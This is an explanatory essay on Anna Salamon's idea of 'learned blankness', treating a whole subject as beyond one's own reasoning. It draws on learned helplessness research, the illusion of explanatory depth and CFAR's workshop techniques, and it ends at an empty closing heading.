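# Learned Blankness: Anna Salamon on Treating Domains as Beyond Understanding

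## The broken dishwasher and the meaning of learned blankness

Learned blankness is the habit of treating a whole subject, such as machines or mathematics, as beyond one's own reasoning. Anna Salamon introduced the term on 18 April 2011 in *Learned Blankness*, a short essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning better. At the time she worked at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques in workshops. The essay contains anecdotes and an argument, but no measurements.

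The main anecdote concerns a dishwasher. It broke, and Salamon asked Steve Rayhawk to look at it because he was "good with mechanical things". He told her the drain had a clog. She asked how he knew, and he pointed at a pool of water that had backed up. They cleared the clog and the machine ran again. Salamon felt silly, because the inference took no knowledge of dishwashers: water was standing where it should have drained away, so perhaps something was blocking the drain. (Rayhawk later suggested the name "learned blankness" too.)

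Salamon reconstructs what she thought before she called him. She classed the problem as a "mechanical thing" in less than ten seconds, then remembered that she "didn't know how mechanical things worked". She also vaguely believed that mechanical things work in some special way that other people knew and she didn't, and at that point she stopped thinking. Because she had classed the problem before she examined the machine, she never asked why there was water at the bottom.

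She calls the remembered sentence a cached thought, a phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cached Thoughts* (2007). Yudkowsky, who wrote many of LessWrong's founding essays, borrows the idea from computing, where a program saves time by storing a result and looking it up later. His example is a man who heard from a know-it-all neighbour that you take down a chimney by knocking out the fireplace and letting the bricks drop, level by level. Years later the man tried this, with bad results, though he had no reason to trust the neighbour about chimneys. Yudkowsky thinks people need caching because nobody has time to work out everything afresh, but that it causes trouble when a stored answer goes unexamined.

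Salamon links two other essays by Yudkowsky at the top of her own. *Semantic Stopsigns* (2007) takes up Jonathan Wallace's suggestion that some words work like traffic signals, so that people stop thinking when they reach them. Yudkowsky says you can recognize such a word by a failure to consider the obvious next question, and that a word is a stopsign only for a particular person. The dishwasher fits this well, since Salamon stopped at "mechanical thing" while Rayhawk took it as a reason to look inside. In *Truly Part Of You* (2007), Yudkowsky proposes testing whether you understand something you know by asking whether you could work it out again if someone deleted it from your mind.

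### What the term covers

Salamon defines learned blankness as "learned helplessness about thinking (in a particular domain)". Psychologists have found that animals and people who have lived through events they could not control may later fail to act even when they do have control. In learned blankness, a person may keep acting but has given up on understanding.

Her maths students show the difference. When she tutored, new students treated the laws of exponents as though they had fallen from the sky on stone tablets. Some worked hard, drilling the procedures or paying for a tutor, but it didn't occur to them that the rules had reasons. One such rule is that 2³ × 2² = 2⁵. A student can rebuild it after forgetting it, and so pass Yudkowsky's test, only if they see that three twos multiplied by two more twos make five twos.

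A commenter under the essay told a similar story from a chemistry class on radioactive decay. The teacher had handed out the formula

*m* = *m*₀ · exp(−0.693 · *t* / *T*),

where *m*₀ is the starting mass, *t* the time elapsed and *T* the half-life, and the students were labouring to memorise it. The commenter pointed out that it only tells you to halve the mass once for each half-life that has passed. (The constant 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, so the expression equals *m*₀ · (½)^(*t*/*T*).) The class was relieved. A test question still asked for the constant.

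Learned blankness differs from plain ignorance. Salamon knew little about dishwashers before the repair and presumably little more after it, but she had the relevant evidence in front of her and the ability to draw the conclusion, and she faults herself for using neither. She also distinguishes blankness from deciding to leave a subject alone. Directed attention is useful, she writes, and nobody should re-examine everything. Someone who ignores car engines because they have other work to do still thinks of engines as something they could look into. She also sees nothing wrong with calling a plumber and accepting that he knows more. She warns against walling off your own impressions because you imagine that the domain is chaotic or that reasoning about it takes some special skill.

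Several of her other examples involve this last belief. Sandra, who isn't "good with computers", runs to her roommate when her computer breaks. The roommate clicks on different things, searches Google and puzzles it out. Salamon credits Zack Davis with observing that being good with computers seems to consist largely of this willingness to play around. If so, Sandra could also do much of what she thinks takes a gift.

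Salamon also gives an example from science, where more is at stake. Most scientists know that a p-value of 0.05 is good. (A p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as the ones observed if there were no real effect.) Salamon writes that many of them don't know why it is good, and don't realise that the reason is something they could understand. The blankness is the second failure, since a scientist who simply didn't know the reason could look it up. Salamon guesses that most people treat most of their surroundings with the same blankness.

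### Habit, fear and social comfort

Salamon names three causes and doesn't present the list as complete. The simplest is habit: you don't think about something because you aren't used to thinking about it. The dishwasher seems to be an example of this.

Another is the wish to avoid early blunders that would force you to face your own incompetence. Salamon gives the example of writing fiction, which she is unskilled at. Noticing this is painful, so most of her mind would rather not write, or would write half-heartedly. A drink of alcohol helps, and since alcohol adds no skill, the obstacle was probably the pain of noticing. She thinks many pure mathematicians avoid philosophy and social science for a similar reason.

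The remaining cause is social. If a boss or spouse would resent your disagreement, it can be more comfortable to "not understand" the subject at all. One commenter described a harsher version, in which people who think about a problem outside their job and get it wrong are blamed for not going to an expert.

Commenters also raised a cause that fits none of the three very well. Many people who call themselves bad with computers are afraid of wrecking the machine or losing their files, and they can't tell which actions are dangerous. This fear can be reasonable, so not all reluctance to tinker is blankness. One commenter had tried to install Linux on a spare hard drive, as a precaution, and still ended up locked out of the whole computer.

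### How well the analogy with learned helplessness holds

Salamon borrowed the word "learned" from Martin Seligman, who ran the best-known of the original learned helplessness experiments with Steven Maier in 1967. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes an experiment with three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group received electric shocks in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel with the nose. Dogs in the yoked group received shocks of the same number, length and pattern, but their panel did nothing. A control group received no shocks. A day later, every dog went into a shuttle box, a chamber divided by a barrier, where it could end the shock by jumping over. The escape dogs and the unshocked dogs jumped readily, but six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped. Since the escape dogs had received the same shocks, Maier and Seligman concluded that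 the harm came from the lack of control.

Between 1965 and 1969, researchers studied about 150 dogs that had been given inescapable shocks. About two thirds later failed to learn to escape, while the rest seemed normal, with none in between. Of several hundred dogs that had not been given inescapable shocks, about 95% learned to escape.

Maier and Seligman define control by comparing two probabilities, that of an outcome when the animal makes some response and that of the same outcome when it doesn't:

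P(outcome | response) versus P(outcome | no response).

The animal has some control unless the two are equal for every response. According to the original theory, the yoked dogs learned that the two were equal and expected this to continue, so they had less motive to try. They also had trouble noticing success. A dog without this history usually learned quickly after one lucky jump, but about a third of the dogs with it jumped once, escaped, and then went back to sitting through the shocks.

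Research on people comes closer to Salamon's subject. Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, ran four experiments with college students, each pairing one of two bad experiences with one of two tests. The experience was either a loud tone students could not turn off or insoluble discrimination problems, in which every answer was equally likely to succeed. The test was either escaping a noise by moving a hand across a small shuttle box or solving anagrams. Students who had faced insoluble problems did worse on both tests than students who had faced soluble ones or none, even though every anagram had a solution. The inescapable tone had a similar effect.

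The anagrams also shared a pattern. Taking the fifth, third, first, second and fourth letters of each one gives the answer, so ISOEN becomes NOISE. In a related experiment by Miller and Seligman, which Maier and Seligman report, non-depressed students needed on average 6.9 solutions in a row to notice the pattern after inescapable noise, against 4.5 after escapable noise and 3.7 after none. So a history of futile effort can make people slower to notice a pattern, which is roughly what Salamon's argument needs.

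But the analogy is loose in at least two places. First, the students in these experiments had met a situation in which effort was useless. The dishwasher story describes no such situation, Salamon doesn't mention ever having tried and failed to fix a machine, and none of her three causes requires repeated failure. Second, Hiroto and Seligman's main finding was that helplessness spreads, from noise to anagrams and from puzzles to noise, so much so that they suggested it might be an induced "trait", whereas blankness as Salamon describes it stays within a domain. Another of her examples (also called Sandra) thinks carefully about her programming job while her car, her lunch and her relationship all work "by magic".

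Two further results favour Salamon, because they concern what people believe about a task as well as what has happened to them. In a 1974 experiment, Hiroto told half his students that the hand shuttle box tested skill and the other half that chance governed it. Those who heard "chance" tended to respond poorly regardless of what they had experienced beforehand. Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman (1976), in *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, found that depressed students improved strikingly when they blamed their failures on the difficulty of the problems rather than their own incompetence. "I'm not good with mechanical things" is the more damaging kind of judgement, because it blames the speaker's own incompetence. However, these studies used laboratory tasks such as anagrams, and none measured whether people gave up on a whole field.

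### Whether blankness is learned

One reader objected to the name in the comments: "What makes you think this 'blankness' is learned?" The commenter knew many people who believed they could do or know almost anything correctly, and thought the difference was probably related to intelligence, openness and tolerance for risk. Another reader answered that American children learn blankness early, from teachers who scold them for jumping ahead and parents who warn that they might break something. Neither reader gave data, but the older experiments are compatible with the objection. A third of the dogs did not become helpless after inescapable shock, and Hiroto found that students who already attributed events to luck became helpless more easily.

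Five years later, Maier and Seligman reversed their original theory in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016). They now hold that passivity is the unlearned reaction to prolonged aversive events, and that what animals learn is control.

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, lay out the evidence, most of it from male rats. Prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-releasing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem, and this produces the passivity and fear. When a rat can stop the shock by turning a wheel, circuits involving the medial prefrontal cortex detect the control and quiet those cells. When researchers silenced the prefrontal region, rats still learned to turn the wheel, but later they behaved as badly as rats that had had no control. When researchers activated the region during inescapable shock, the rats later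 escaped well. The new account also explains why helplessness in the dogs had vanished by 48 hours after a single session, which is odd for a learned expectation but less odd for a temporary change in the sensitivity of brainstem cells.

The revision isn't settled. Control did not protect female rats, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel through a different brain system, one that handles habits. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021), a commentary on the reversal, argues that the evidence is still insufficient. Research in humans is at an earlier stage, but *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex* (2021), a brain-imaging study of healthy adults, found that the region involved was the one the rat work would predict.

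The old theory would have us look for an experience that taught Salamon to give up on machines. If the revision is right, and if it applies to thinking at all, there may have been no such experience, and she would instead lack any experience of reasoning about a machine successfully. That explanation fits her first cause, simple habit, better than the old theory does, and she uses the phrase "blank defaults" for areas people have never thought about. It would also support the 2011 objection to the name.

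How far Maier and Seligman's account applies to learned blankness is doubtful, however. The default they describe is a reaction to prolonged aversive events, and a broken dishwasher is not really one. People may avoid a subject because they fear looking incompetent or annoying a spouse, and those fears would have the same effect whichever theory of shocked rats is true. Salamon's description of learned blankness and her distinction between it and ordinary ignorance don't depend on the rat research either.

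Part of blankness must also be learned, whatever explains the rest. Everyone may start out not thinking about machines, but "I'm not good with mechanical things" is a belief about oneself, and Salamon must have picked it up from other people or from some half-forgotten failure before she could recall it in front of the dishwasher.

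## Asking questions for ten minutes or calling a specialist

Wherever a belief like "I'm not good with mechanical things" comes from, Salamon thinks a person can do something about it. Her advice fills only a few lines at the end of *Learned Blankness*. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Notice a domain that you care about and have been treating as blank.
2. Set a timer for ten minutes and write down as many questions about it as you can (CFAR's workshops also use timed exercises).
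3. Better still, spend time with people for whom the domain isn't blank.
4. Do small everyday tasks that are new to you.
5. Ask which subskills could serve as stepping-stones.
6. If fear gets in the way, ask "I wonder what it would take to…" and finish the sentence with your goal. You don't have to answer.
7. Look up the answers, and enjoy becoming more competent.

Salamon ties only the "I wonder" question to particular causes, the fear of exposing one's own incompetence and the fear of upsetting someone else. Her examples are feeling comfortable dancing and writing fiction without fear. Most of the other steps seem to work on habit, since they prompt some thoughts where there used to be none. Small tasks should also help with the fear of blundering, because a blunder on a small task does little harm, and people can look things up without anyone watching. The steps help least with the social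 cause, since writing down questions at home won't stop a boss from resenting disagreement.

Salamon offers no evidence that the steps work, and readers quickly questioned the first one, asking how people would notice blank domains that they habitually ignore. One commenter added that even if such a domain briefly came to mind, people might not realize they were treating it as blank. Another suggested looking for problems you are doing nothing about and asking why. If the reason is laziness, as with the laundry, you don't need to look further. If the reason is "I don't know how", quite often you just haven't thought about it. Someone else recommended reading blogs on unfamiliar subjects, because even a half-forgotten post leaves enough of an outline to reason from later.

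The do-nothing test works well for household faults, but it only catches things you already recognise as problems. It would miss a scientist who uses p-values without knowing why they matter, because the scientist hasn't left any task undone. For that kind of blankness, reading widely and talking to people who know the subject probably work better.

### A cold radiator

Suppose a tenant's bedroom radiator has been cold for a month, and the tenant has been sleeping in a jumper. If asked why, the tenant would say "I don't know how heating works", which is the kind of reason the test is meant to identify.

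Ten minutes is enough time to think of several questions about the radiator. Are the other radiators warm? Is this one cold all over, or only at the top? Is the valve at the side open? What is the small square peg near the top for? Most of these can be answered without expertise, by touching the metal. Doing so shows that the other radiators are warm, and that this one is hot at the bottom and cold at the top.

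A friend who owns a house tells the tenant that air sometimes collects in radiators. The tenant looks this up and learns that trapped air keeps hot water out of the upper part, and that turning the peg with a cheap key lets it out. Letting out the air is the small unfamiliar task. Learning to read the boiler's pressure gauge is a useful stepping-stone, since letting out air can lower the pressure. A tenant who is afraid of flooding the room can ask, "I wonder what it would take to feel comfortable opening that valve?" A plausible answer is a towel, a bowl and switching the heating off first.

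If every radiator had been cold, the tenant would have needed a heating engineer, but could at least have told the engineer something useful on the phone.

### When a quick look pays

A small calculation helps with the choice between looking and calling. Let *p* be the chance that a quick look solves the problem, *C* the cost it would save, and *L* the cost of looking. Then looking pays on average when

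*p* × *C* > *L*.

Suppose the engineer charges $120 and the tenant values time at $24 an hour, so that spending a quarter of an hour looking costs $6. Looking is worthwhile if *p* is above 6/120, or 5%. If the tenant could fix three in ten such faults, spending $6 worth of time looking would save an average of $36 in fees.

The threshold is low enough that a rough guess at *p* will usually do. Salamon in effect set *p* at zero when she faced the dishwasher, so no saving could have made looking worthwhile, even though it would have taken only ten seconds of thought.

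The calculation covers only the decision to spend the first quarter of an hour. If that turns up nothing, the next quarter of an hour is usually less likely to help, and at some point calling the engineer is the better choice. One commenter spent half an hour trying to fix a toilet before finding out that a roommate had shut off the water. The commenter admitted that leaving the problem to somebody else would have saved time, but next time will check early on whether the water is on. The calculation leaves out this benefit, so it somewhat undervalues investigating faults that are likely to recur.

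It also doesn't address who should do the repair. Someone who can work out that a boiler is faulty may still not be qualified to open the gas line.

### Why not leave it to the people who know?

Several commenters thought Salamon undervalued specialisation. One retold a story, probably untrue, in which British officer candidates are asked how to dig a trench and the right answer is to have a sergeant do it. On this view, Salamon did know how to fix a dishwasher, since finding Steve Rayhawk and telling him about it worked.

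The longest version of the objection came from a commenter who argued that nobody can know everything and that people get better at what they do repeatedly. The commenter pointed out that mathematicians produce about 100,000 new theorems a year, so keeping up would mean learning one every three or four waking minutes. In the commenter's view, if someone shows an Egyptian hieroglyph to an expert on Mayan writing, she should give them a colleague's phone number and return to the work that only she can do.

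The best reply kept the Mayan expert but changed the question to whether the sign is an ankh. She can probably answer that without calling anyone, unless her mind goes blank at the word "Egyptian". Another commenter agreed that people have to treat most technology as a black box, but said the real issue is whether they are willing to look inside when it malfunctions.

I think these replies succeed, though they concede a good deal.

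They leave the trench, the hieroglyphs and most dishwashers to specialists, and ask only that people take a brief look first. Looking also helps people deal with the specialist. If you know nothing about cars, you can't judge whether a mechanic is honest when he says he had to replace an unfamiliar part. One commenter went further and wanted to drop the word "expert", citing a friend who needed two knee operations and learned only at the second that surgeons could use either titanium or dissolving screws. That is a good reason to ask a surgeon about the options, but it hardly shows that a patient can choose the better screw without a surgeon.

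### When looking can break something

The fear of breaking a computer fits into the same calculation. One commenter put the cost of a ruined machine at perhaps $1,000 to $2,000, which is far more than a repair. If *q* is the chance of doing damage and *D* its cost, the condition becomes

*p* × *C* > *L* + *q* × *D*.

Suppose a repair would cost $120, tinkering would take $6 worth of time, and the computer would cost $1,500 to replace. With a 2% chance of wrecking it, the expected cost of tinkering is $36, so tinkering is worthwhile only if it has a better than 30% chance of working. With an 8% chance of wrecking it, the expected cost is $126, more than the repair itself, so tinkering isn't worthwhile even if it's sure to work otherwise. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a fairly small risk of a large loss can justify leaving the machine alone.

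But reading an error message carries almost no risk, and a programmer in the comments said that reading it was sometimes all they did to help a colleague. So the fear is a reason to separate reading from making changes. Separate accounts can also make changes safer. One commenter gave their mother an ordinary account on her laptop and a separate administrator account. As long as she isn't prompted for the administrator password, she knows that the worst she can do is delete files.

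More experienced people are at risk too. A commenter who had wiped out data while making a backup said it happened only after they had grown confident and skipped a step.

### Expecting problems to have solutions

Much depends on *p*, and people seem to differ in how high they set it before they look. *Learned Blankness and Expectations of Solubility*, a short 2022 LessWrong post that its author labels "babble", discusses this difference. The author had pointed out areas of blankness to smart people and often heard that the problem wasn't solvable. The author thought very smart people tend to expect solutions, and that this expectation is an "alief", a gut-level attitude that may differ from what the person would say they believe.

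The post's modest examples include tying a string to a bedside lamp switch to turn the lamp off from bed, and briefly opening a boiler's valve after hearing odd noises and seeing that the pressure gauge was outside the range in the manual. According to the post, trying to solve problems also gradually corrects your sense of which kinds really can't be solved.

The author admits an obvious confounder. Very smart people may expect solutions because they are better at finding them, and others may be right to expect less of themselves, in which case both groups have set *p* correctly. The author replies that many of the problems aren't hard. Thinking of using a piece of string doesn't require an IQ of 150, and the difficult part seems to be believing that a minor annoyance can be fixed.

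This helps a little, but the author's examples are ones she remembers, and she would be less likely to remember a string that failed to work. A comment under the post is more useful. The commenter's mother believes that people can solve anything they put their mind to, and she readily solves everyday problems in areas she knows, but she hardly tries with computers. Her general intelligence is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. However, she has less experience with computers, and she may be right that her chances with them are worse.

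The author could think of only one observation that might distinguish the two explanations, whether attempts to train people to expect solutions succeed. A proper test would have to give this training to randomly chosen people and count how many more problems they solved than the rest.

### The opposite error

Setting *p* too high is also a mistake. One commenter on Salamon's essay argued that her remedies help only if people tend to underestimate themselves at unfamiliar tasks, and there is good evidence that people often overestimate how well they understand things.

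The best-known experiments are by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who in 2002 described an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they try to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the design. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Then they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

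The philosopher Ylikoski (2009) reports in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that in versions where participants gave a new rating after every stage, the ratings dropped strongly each time, and many people were shocked at how little they knew. Researchers who later used the data from two of the studies put the effect at *d* = 0.49, a difference of about half a standard deviation between the ratings before and after. The illusion was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, for film plots and for procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't explain it.

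Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, considers regression to the mean as another explanation for the drop. Someone who happens to give an unusually high rating the first time will tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, even if nothing has changed. This may explain part of the drop but is less likely to explain all of it, since chance errors should also affect people's ratings of their knowledge about capital cities and pasta.

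Keil suggested several causes. People seldom explain how things work, so they seldom discover that they can't, and an explanation has no obvious end point to check themselves against. They may also mistake one level of understanding for another, so that knowing what a car's brakes do feels like knowing about the brake lines and pads. And they confuse what they remember with what they could work out by looking at the object.

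### How one person can make both errors

Someone who loads a dishwasher every evening might overestimate how well she understands it, rating herself five out of seven but failing to explain how it drains. When it floods, she might then underestimate her ability to reason about it and decide that she can't do so at all.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes how people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. In English, "How does this work?" can mean either. Knowing which button to press on a dishwasher feels like understanding it, and is enough until the machine breaks. A commenter on Salamon's essay suggested that a breakdown may shake people's confidence the way a failed explanation does.

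The commenter also noticed that fixing a fault often takes less knowledge than explaining the whole machine, especially when the machine is there to look at and play with. One cause Keil gives for people overrating their understanding in the laboratory is that they forget how much it depends on seeing the object. That dependence is also a reason to look at the object when it is available, as it was in Salamon's kitchen, where the machine was in plain view with a pool of water in it.

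The two errors can also occur in different subjects. Gaviria and Corredor cite a finding that graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field, but not everyday ones such as how WiFi works. Consistent with this, their earlier work suggested that people overestimate more on topics they feel they ought to know about. But in their 2024 experiment, which asked 255 students about national history, that feeling had no direct effect on how much they overestimated.

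Trying to explain how things work can reduce overconfidence, but it could make blankness worse. In one of Wilson's experiments, people who had tried to explain six devices lowered their ratings of their own understanding even more for six similar devices they hadn't explained. That is useful for someone overconfident, but someone who already thinks she isn't "good with computers" might fail to explain her laptop and give up on the printer too. Salamon's exercise only involves asking questions, which is hard to fail at, so it is probably a safer way for her to start.

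### Looking up the answer

When Salamon told readers to look up the answers, she meant Google and Wikipedia. Now people often ask an AI model, which is quicker but may make it harder to tell whether they have understood anything. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people tend to feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and that they may take a shallow explanation for a deep one when they trust the source. It predicts that such illusions will grow as access gets easier. Wilson reports some supporting evidence from a 2016 study, in which people rated their understanding of made-up phenomena higher after hearing that scientists understood them and that the information was easy to get. But the study didn't involve AI and measured only how much people felt they understood, so it doesn't show whether a model's explanation teaches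 them anything. A tenant who asks a model what is wrong with the radiator and follows the instructions has, in effect, called a specialist. To find out whether they also learned something, they could close the chat and try to write down why air at the top keeps the metal cold.

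## How the idea appears in CFAR's workshops

Salamon co-founded CFAR the year after she published *Learned Blankness*. Between 2012 and 2020, CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or more for close to two thousand people, charging $3,900 for its workshops. Several of its techniques look a lot like the advice at the end of her essay, but the documented connection is weaker than the resemblance suggests. Most of the techniques have either another stated origin or no stated origin.

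### Who used the term

The clearest mention comes from another of CFAR's founders, Julia Galef (2013), in *Three ways CFAR has changed my view of rationality*. Galef compares the skills CFAR teaches, including noticing and overcoming learned helplessness, to linear algebra, which physicists and engineers both need. She also writes that calling up a feeling of curiosity "can help you conquer motivated cognition and learned blankness". Motivated cognition is reasoning towards the conclusion you would like. Salamon's "I wonder what it would take to…" similarly tries to replace fear with curiosity. Galef had by then spent a year and a half helping to develop and test techniques, but she offers the point as her own impression and gives no results for it.

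Salamon returned to the term in 2015, in a footnote to advice on learning soft skills such as networking. She thought learned blankness seemed related to how people get stuck trying the same few things repeatedly. One exercise she recommends, invented by Zak Vance, is to spend five minutes explaining why a skill you lack is really the same as one you already have. Her example was that networking at conferences is just programming. The exercise challenges the belief that an unfamiliar domain needs some special ability, though Salamon warns against believing everything you write, since you are still a beginner.

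Sabien (2021), in *Participant Handbook*, recommends this advice as further reading. The Handbook is the reference text for people who have attended a workshop, so they could at least have come across the idea there. But its glossary has no entry for learned blankness, and no Handbook chapter is among the later posts that link to Salamon's essay. Sabien does cite Seligman's work on dogs, in a chapter about breaking one's aversions into their parts.

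A third mention comes from outside CFAR. In 2016 a LessWrong user called ScottL compiled an *Unofficial Canon on Applied Rationality* from CFAR's videos, blogs and other websites. One entry is "alienated birthrights", meaning things that everyone should be able to do and enjoy but that many people avoid because they believe "I am bad at that". ScottL notes that this is similar to learned blankness. The ideas are similar, although a birthright is something people do, such as singing or dancing, and Salamon was mainly concerned with what people try to understand. ScottL had never attended a workshop and warned that the descriptions might not reflect what CFAR taught, so the comparison is poor evidence of how CFAR itself connected the two ideas.

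### Finding the blank areas

CFAR's nearest answer to the readers who asked Salamon how anyone could notice a blank domain is the bugs list. A "bug" is anything in your life that frustrates you, and a "feature request" is anything that could be much better. *Building a Bugs List prompts* asks for as many of both as you can write down, and then finds ways to ask again:

- A genie will fix everything on the list but then freeze your personality. Would you like to add anything?
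- Someone who knows you well reads the list over your shoulder and doubts that it is complete. What do they think you forgot?
- Walk through your week in your head, starting from when you wake up on Monday. Where are the snags?
- Think for ten to thirty seconds about each of fifteen areas, such as money, sleep and friends.

A final prompt covers missed opportunities, regrets and anything that would embarrass you in front of your heroes. In a workshop, people write for 15 to 25 minutes.

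The imagined friend is probably the most useful prompt for Salamon's purpose, because other people can often see an area that you skip. The walk through the week might also bring up a dishwasher. But the fifteen areas don't include machines, mathematics or science. And because the exercise is a search for dissatisfaction, it would miss Salamon's scientist with the p-values, as would the do-nothing test. The only source given in the prompts is the way programmers talk about bugs.

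### Five minutes by the clock

Once you have a list, you can take a problem from it and try to solve it in five minutes. CFAR called this "focused grit" and later "resolve cycles". *Resolve Cycles* (2022) gives the steps:

1. Set a timer for five minutes and try to solve the problem completely. Making a plan doesn't count, but ordering something online does, since opening a box is easy.
2. If that fails, spend five minutes listing actions that would each take five minutes or less.
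3. Spend another five minutes on the most promising one.

The proposed explanation is that a short timer switches off some habits that usually slow people down, such as rejecting silly ideas and checking whether the task is worth the effort, because only five minutes are at stake. In Salamon's terms, the timer mostly addresses habit. It may also ease the fear of blundering, since nobody expects much of five minutes.

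A resolve cycle is easier to fail at than Salamon's ten minutes of questions, because the goal is to find a solution. *Resolve Cycles* partly guards against discouragement by telling people to count ruled-out options as real work. It also suggests prompts for people who are stuck, including one about which subskills success requires, which is nearly the same as Salamon's advice to look for stepping-stones.

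Even so, *Resolve Cycles* doesn't credit Salamon. It says Kenzi Amodei largely developed the technique while following up with participants after workshops and helping people with their problems in pairs. The idea of thinking against a clock is also older than Salamon's essay. LessWrong's topic page on *Five minute timers* includes *The Third Alternative*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2007, so Salamon and CFAR may both have got the idea from him.

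CFAR rated the technique "anecdotally strong", its label for classes that had little or no formal research behind them but had improved through feedback. It called the theory "post-hoc and untested". The nearest research *Resolve Cycles* cites is by Robert Boice, who found that professors who published a lot often wrote for at least 15 minutes every day, and that getting less productive colleagues to write briefly each day increased their output and gave them more ideas. This supports using short sessions to get started, but Boice's professors already knew how to write, and none of them thought writing was beyond them.

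### Small experiments with fear

Salamon's other two causes, fear of looking incompetent and fear of upsetting people, correspond to CFAR's class on comfort zones. Participants look for things they avoid by asking questions such as what "people like you" can't or aren't allowed to do. They choose one and imagine two futures, one in which they still avoid it and one in which they feel free to do it. If either future feels unacceptable, they stop. Otherwise they devise a small, safe experiment and carry it out, paying attention to their reactions and to what actually happens. They then rest before deciding anything.

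Sabien gives the example of Alex, who is uneasy about being assertive. She goes to a mall and tries to walk straight through a group of people coming the other way. The first time, she veers off at the last second. After a few more tries she finds that people move aside, usually without minding, and by the sixth run she is slightly bored. Afterward, she deliberately doesn't decide whether to become more assertive.

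The class departs from Salamon in that last part. CFAR first called it "comfort zone expansion", assuming that everyone's comfort zone was too small, and early versions drew heavily on exposure therapy, in which a patient faces a feared thing in gradually stronger doses. Instructors found that people used the class to push themselves into behaviour they later regretted. The republished class is called *Comfort Zone Exploration* and leaves open whether the fear is justified. When Salamon asks what it would take to feel comfortable dancing, she assumes that you ought to end up dancing. CFAR's later version seems safer for someone afraid of opening up a computer, because the fear may turn out to be correct.

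The class's long list of influences includes exposure therapy, research on rejection and the mathematics of choosing between known and unknown options, but not Salamon's essay. It also includes Paul Graham's *Keep Your Identity Small*, with the comment that a person who identifies as someone who figures things out alone may fail to notice that they could ask for help. This is almost the reverse of the dishwasher story.

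### Looking inside the box

Of CFAR's classes, a short one on "gears-level understanding" comes closest to Salamon's main point. Imagine a box with a gear sticking out on each side. Someone tells you which way the right-hand gear will move if you turn the left-hand one. With the box closed, you can only decide how far to trust them. If you open it and see how the gears connect, you can work out the answer yourself, and their expertise no longer matters.

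The Handbook suggests asking whether some part of you thinks, as Salamon's Sandra does, that your car works by magic and could just stop. The class also teaches that a gears-level understanding of anything is possible in principle, even if very hard to get in practice. A person with learned blankness lacks this belief.

This class most closely resembles Salamon's essay, but the instructor who created it says he was trying to put into words an intuition he got from an example of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky was confident that his Harry Potter novel could have an impact, even though most such projects don't. *Learned Blankness* may still have influenced the instructor, since he and Salamon worked in the same small circle, but he doesn't mention it in his account.

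One reader of the republished chapter did what the class recommends. The chapter described a person's claim about the gears as wrong, but the reader worked through the directions and replied that the claim was right as worded.

The same instructor taught another short class, on asking whether a lesson would really have prevented the mistake people learned it from. He wrote that people nodded along and some enjoyed having their heads "explode a bit", but as far as he could tell it didn't change how they thought or behaved. The gears class could have the same problem. Salamon would presumably have agreed that boxes can be opened on the morning her dishwasher broke, so agreeing with the idea may not change what people do.

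### What CFAR measured

CFAR did try to find out whether its workshops changed people. It ran a small randomised trial early on. For its 2015 longitudinal study it compared participants' answers before a workshop with their answers later, and it also surveyed two friends of each participant, before the workshop and about a year afterwards. (Answers from the November 2013 workshop went unused, because CFAR changed the survey right after it.)

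A comparison of this kind adds together three things:

observed change = effect of the workshop + change that would have happened anyway + change in how people answer.

The second could be large, because people are likely to sign up for a workshop when they feel stuck, and many of them will feel better a year later whatever they do. The third matters because participants have paid a good deal of money and spent four days learning to describe themselves in new ways. Asking their friends helps, though the friends usually know about the workshop too.

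A randomised trial deals with the second problem, because the people who don't attend also have a year to get unstuck. But a small trial can detect only large effects. With twenty people in each group, for example, the groups have to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and few four-day courses are likely to have an effect that large.

None of this research measured learned blankness. The closest outcome is self-efficacy, the belief that one can achieve a goal. The psychologist Albert Bandura found that people with more self-efficacy tend to take on new challenges and persist through difficulty, so a workshop that raised it might well reduce blankness. But someone can feel capable in general and still treat a whole subject as beyond their understanding. Sandra the programmer, for example, might well score highly on self-efficacy. A better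 test would give people a broken machine and record whether they looked at it before asking for help.

Even a clear improvement wouldn't show which part of a workshop had caused it. When one participant described on LessWrong what he had gained, a commenter suggested that the benefit came less from the techniques than from being around intelligent, like-minded people. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because being around the right people is one of the remedies in Salamon's essay.

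A CFAR staff member replied that the techniques were never the main thing, and compared them to a first programming language. A student learns the syntax of one language but keeps a more general ability to think like a programmer. CFAR hoped participants would keep, among other things, a gut-level expectation "that problems are soluble" and that "magical-looking skills are secretly made up of simple components". This is the strongest sign that the workshops aimed at what Salamon had described, because the staff member named both the false belief in magic and the belief that should replace it. However, this was an aim, and participants' own reports of the results are modest. A year after a workshop, one participant wrote that he thought it had slightly improved several of his skills, which was less than he had expected but still worth the cost.

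### Salamon's doubts and the new workshops

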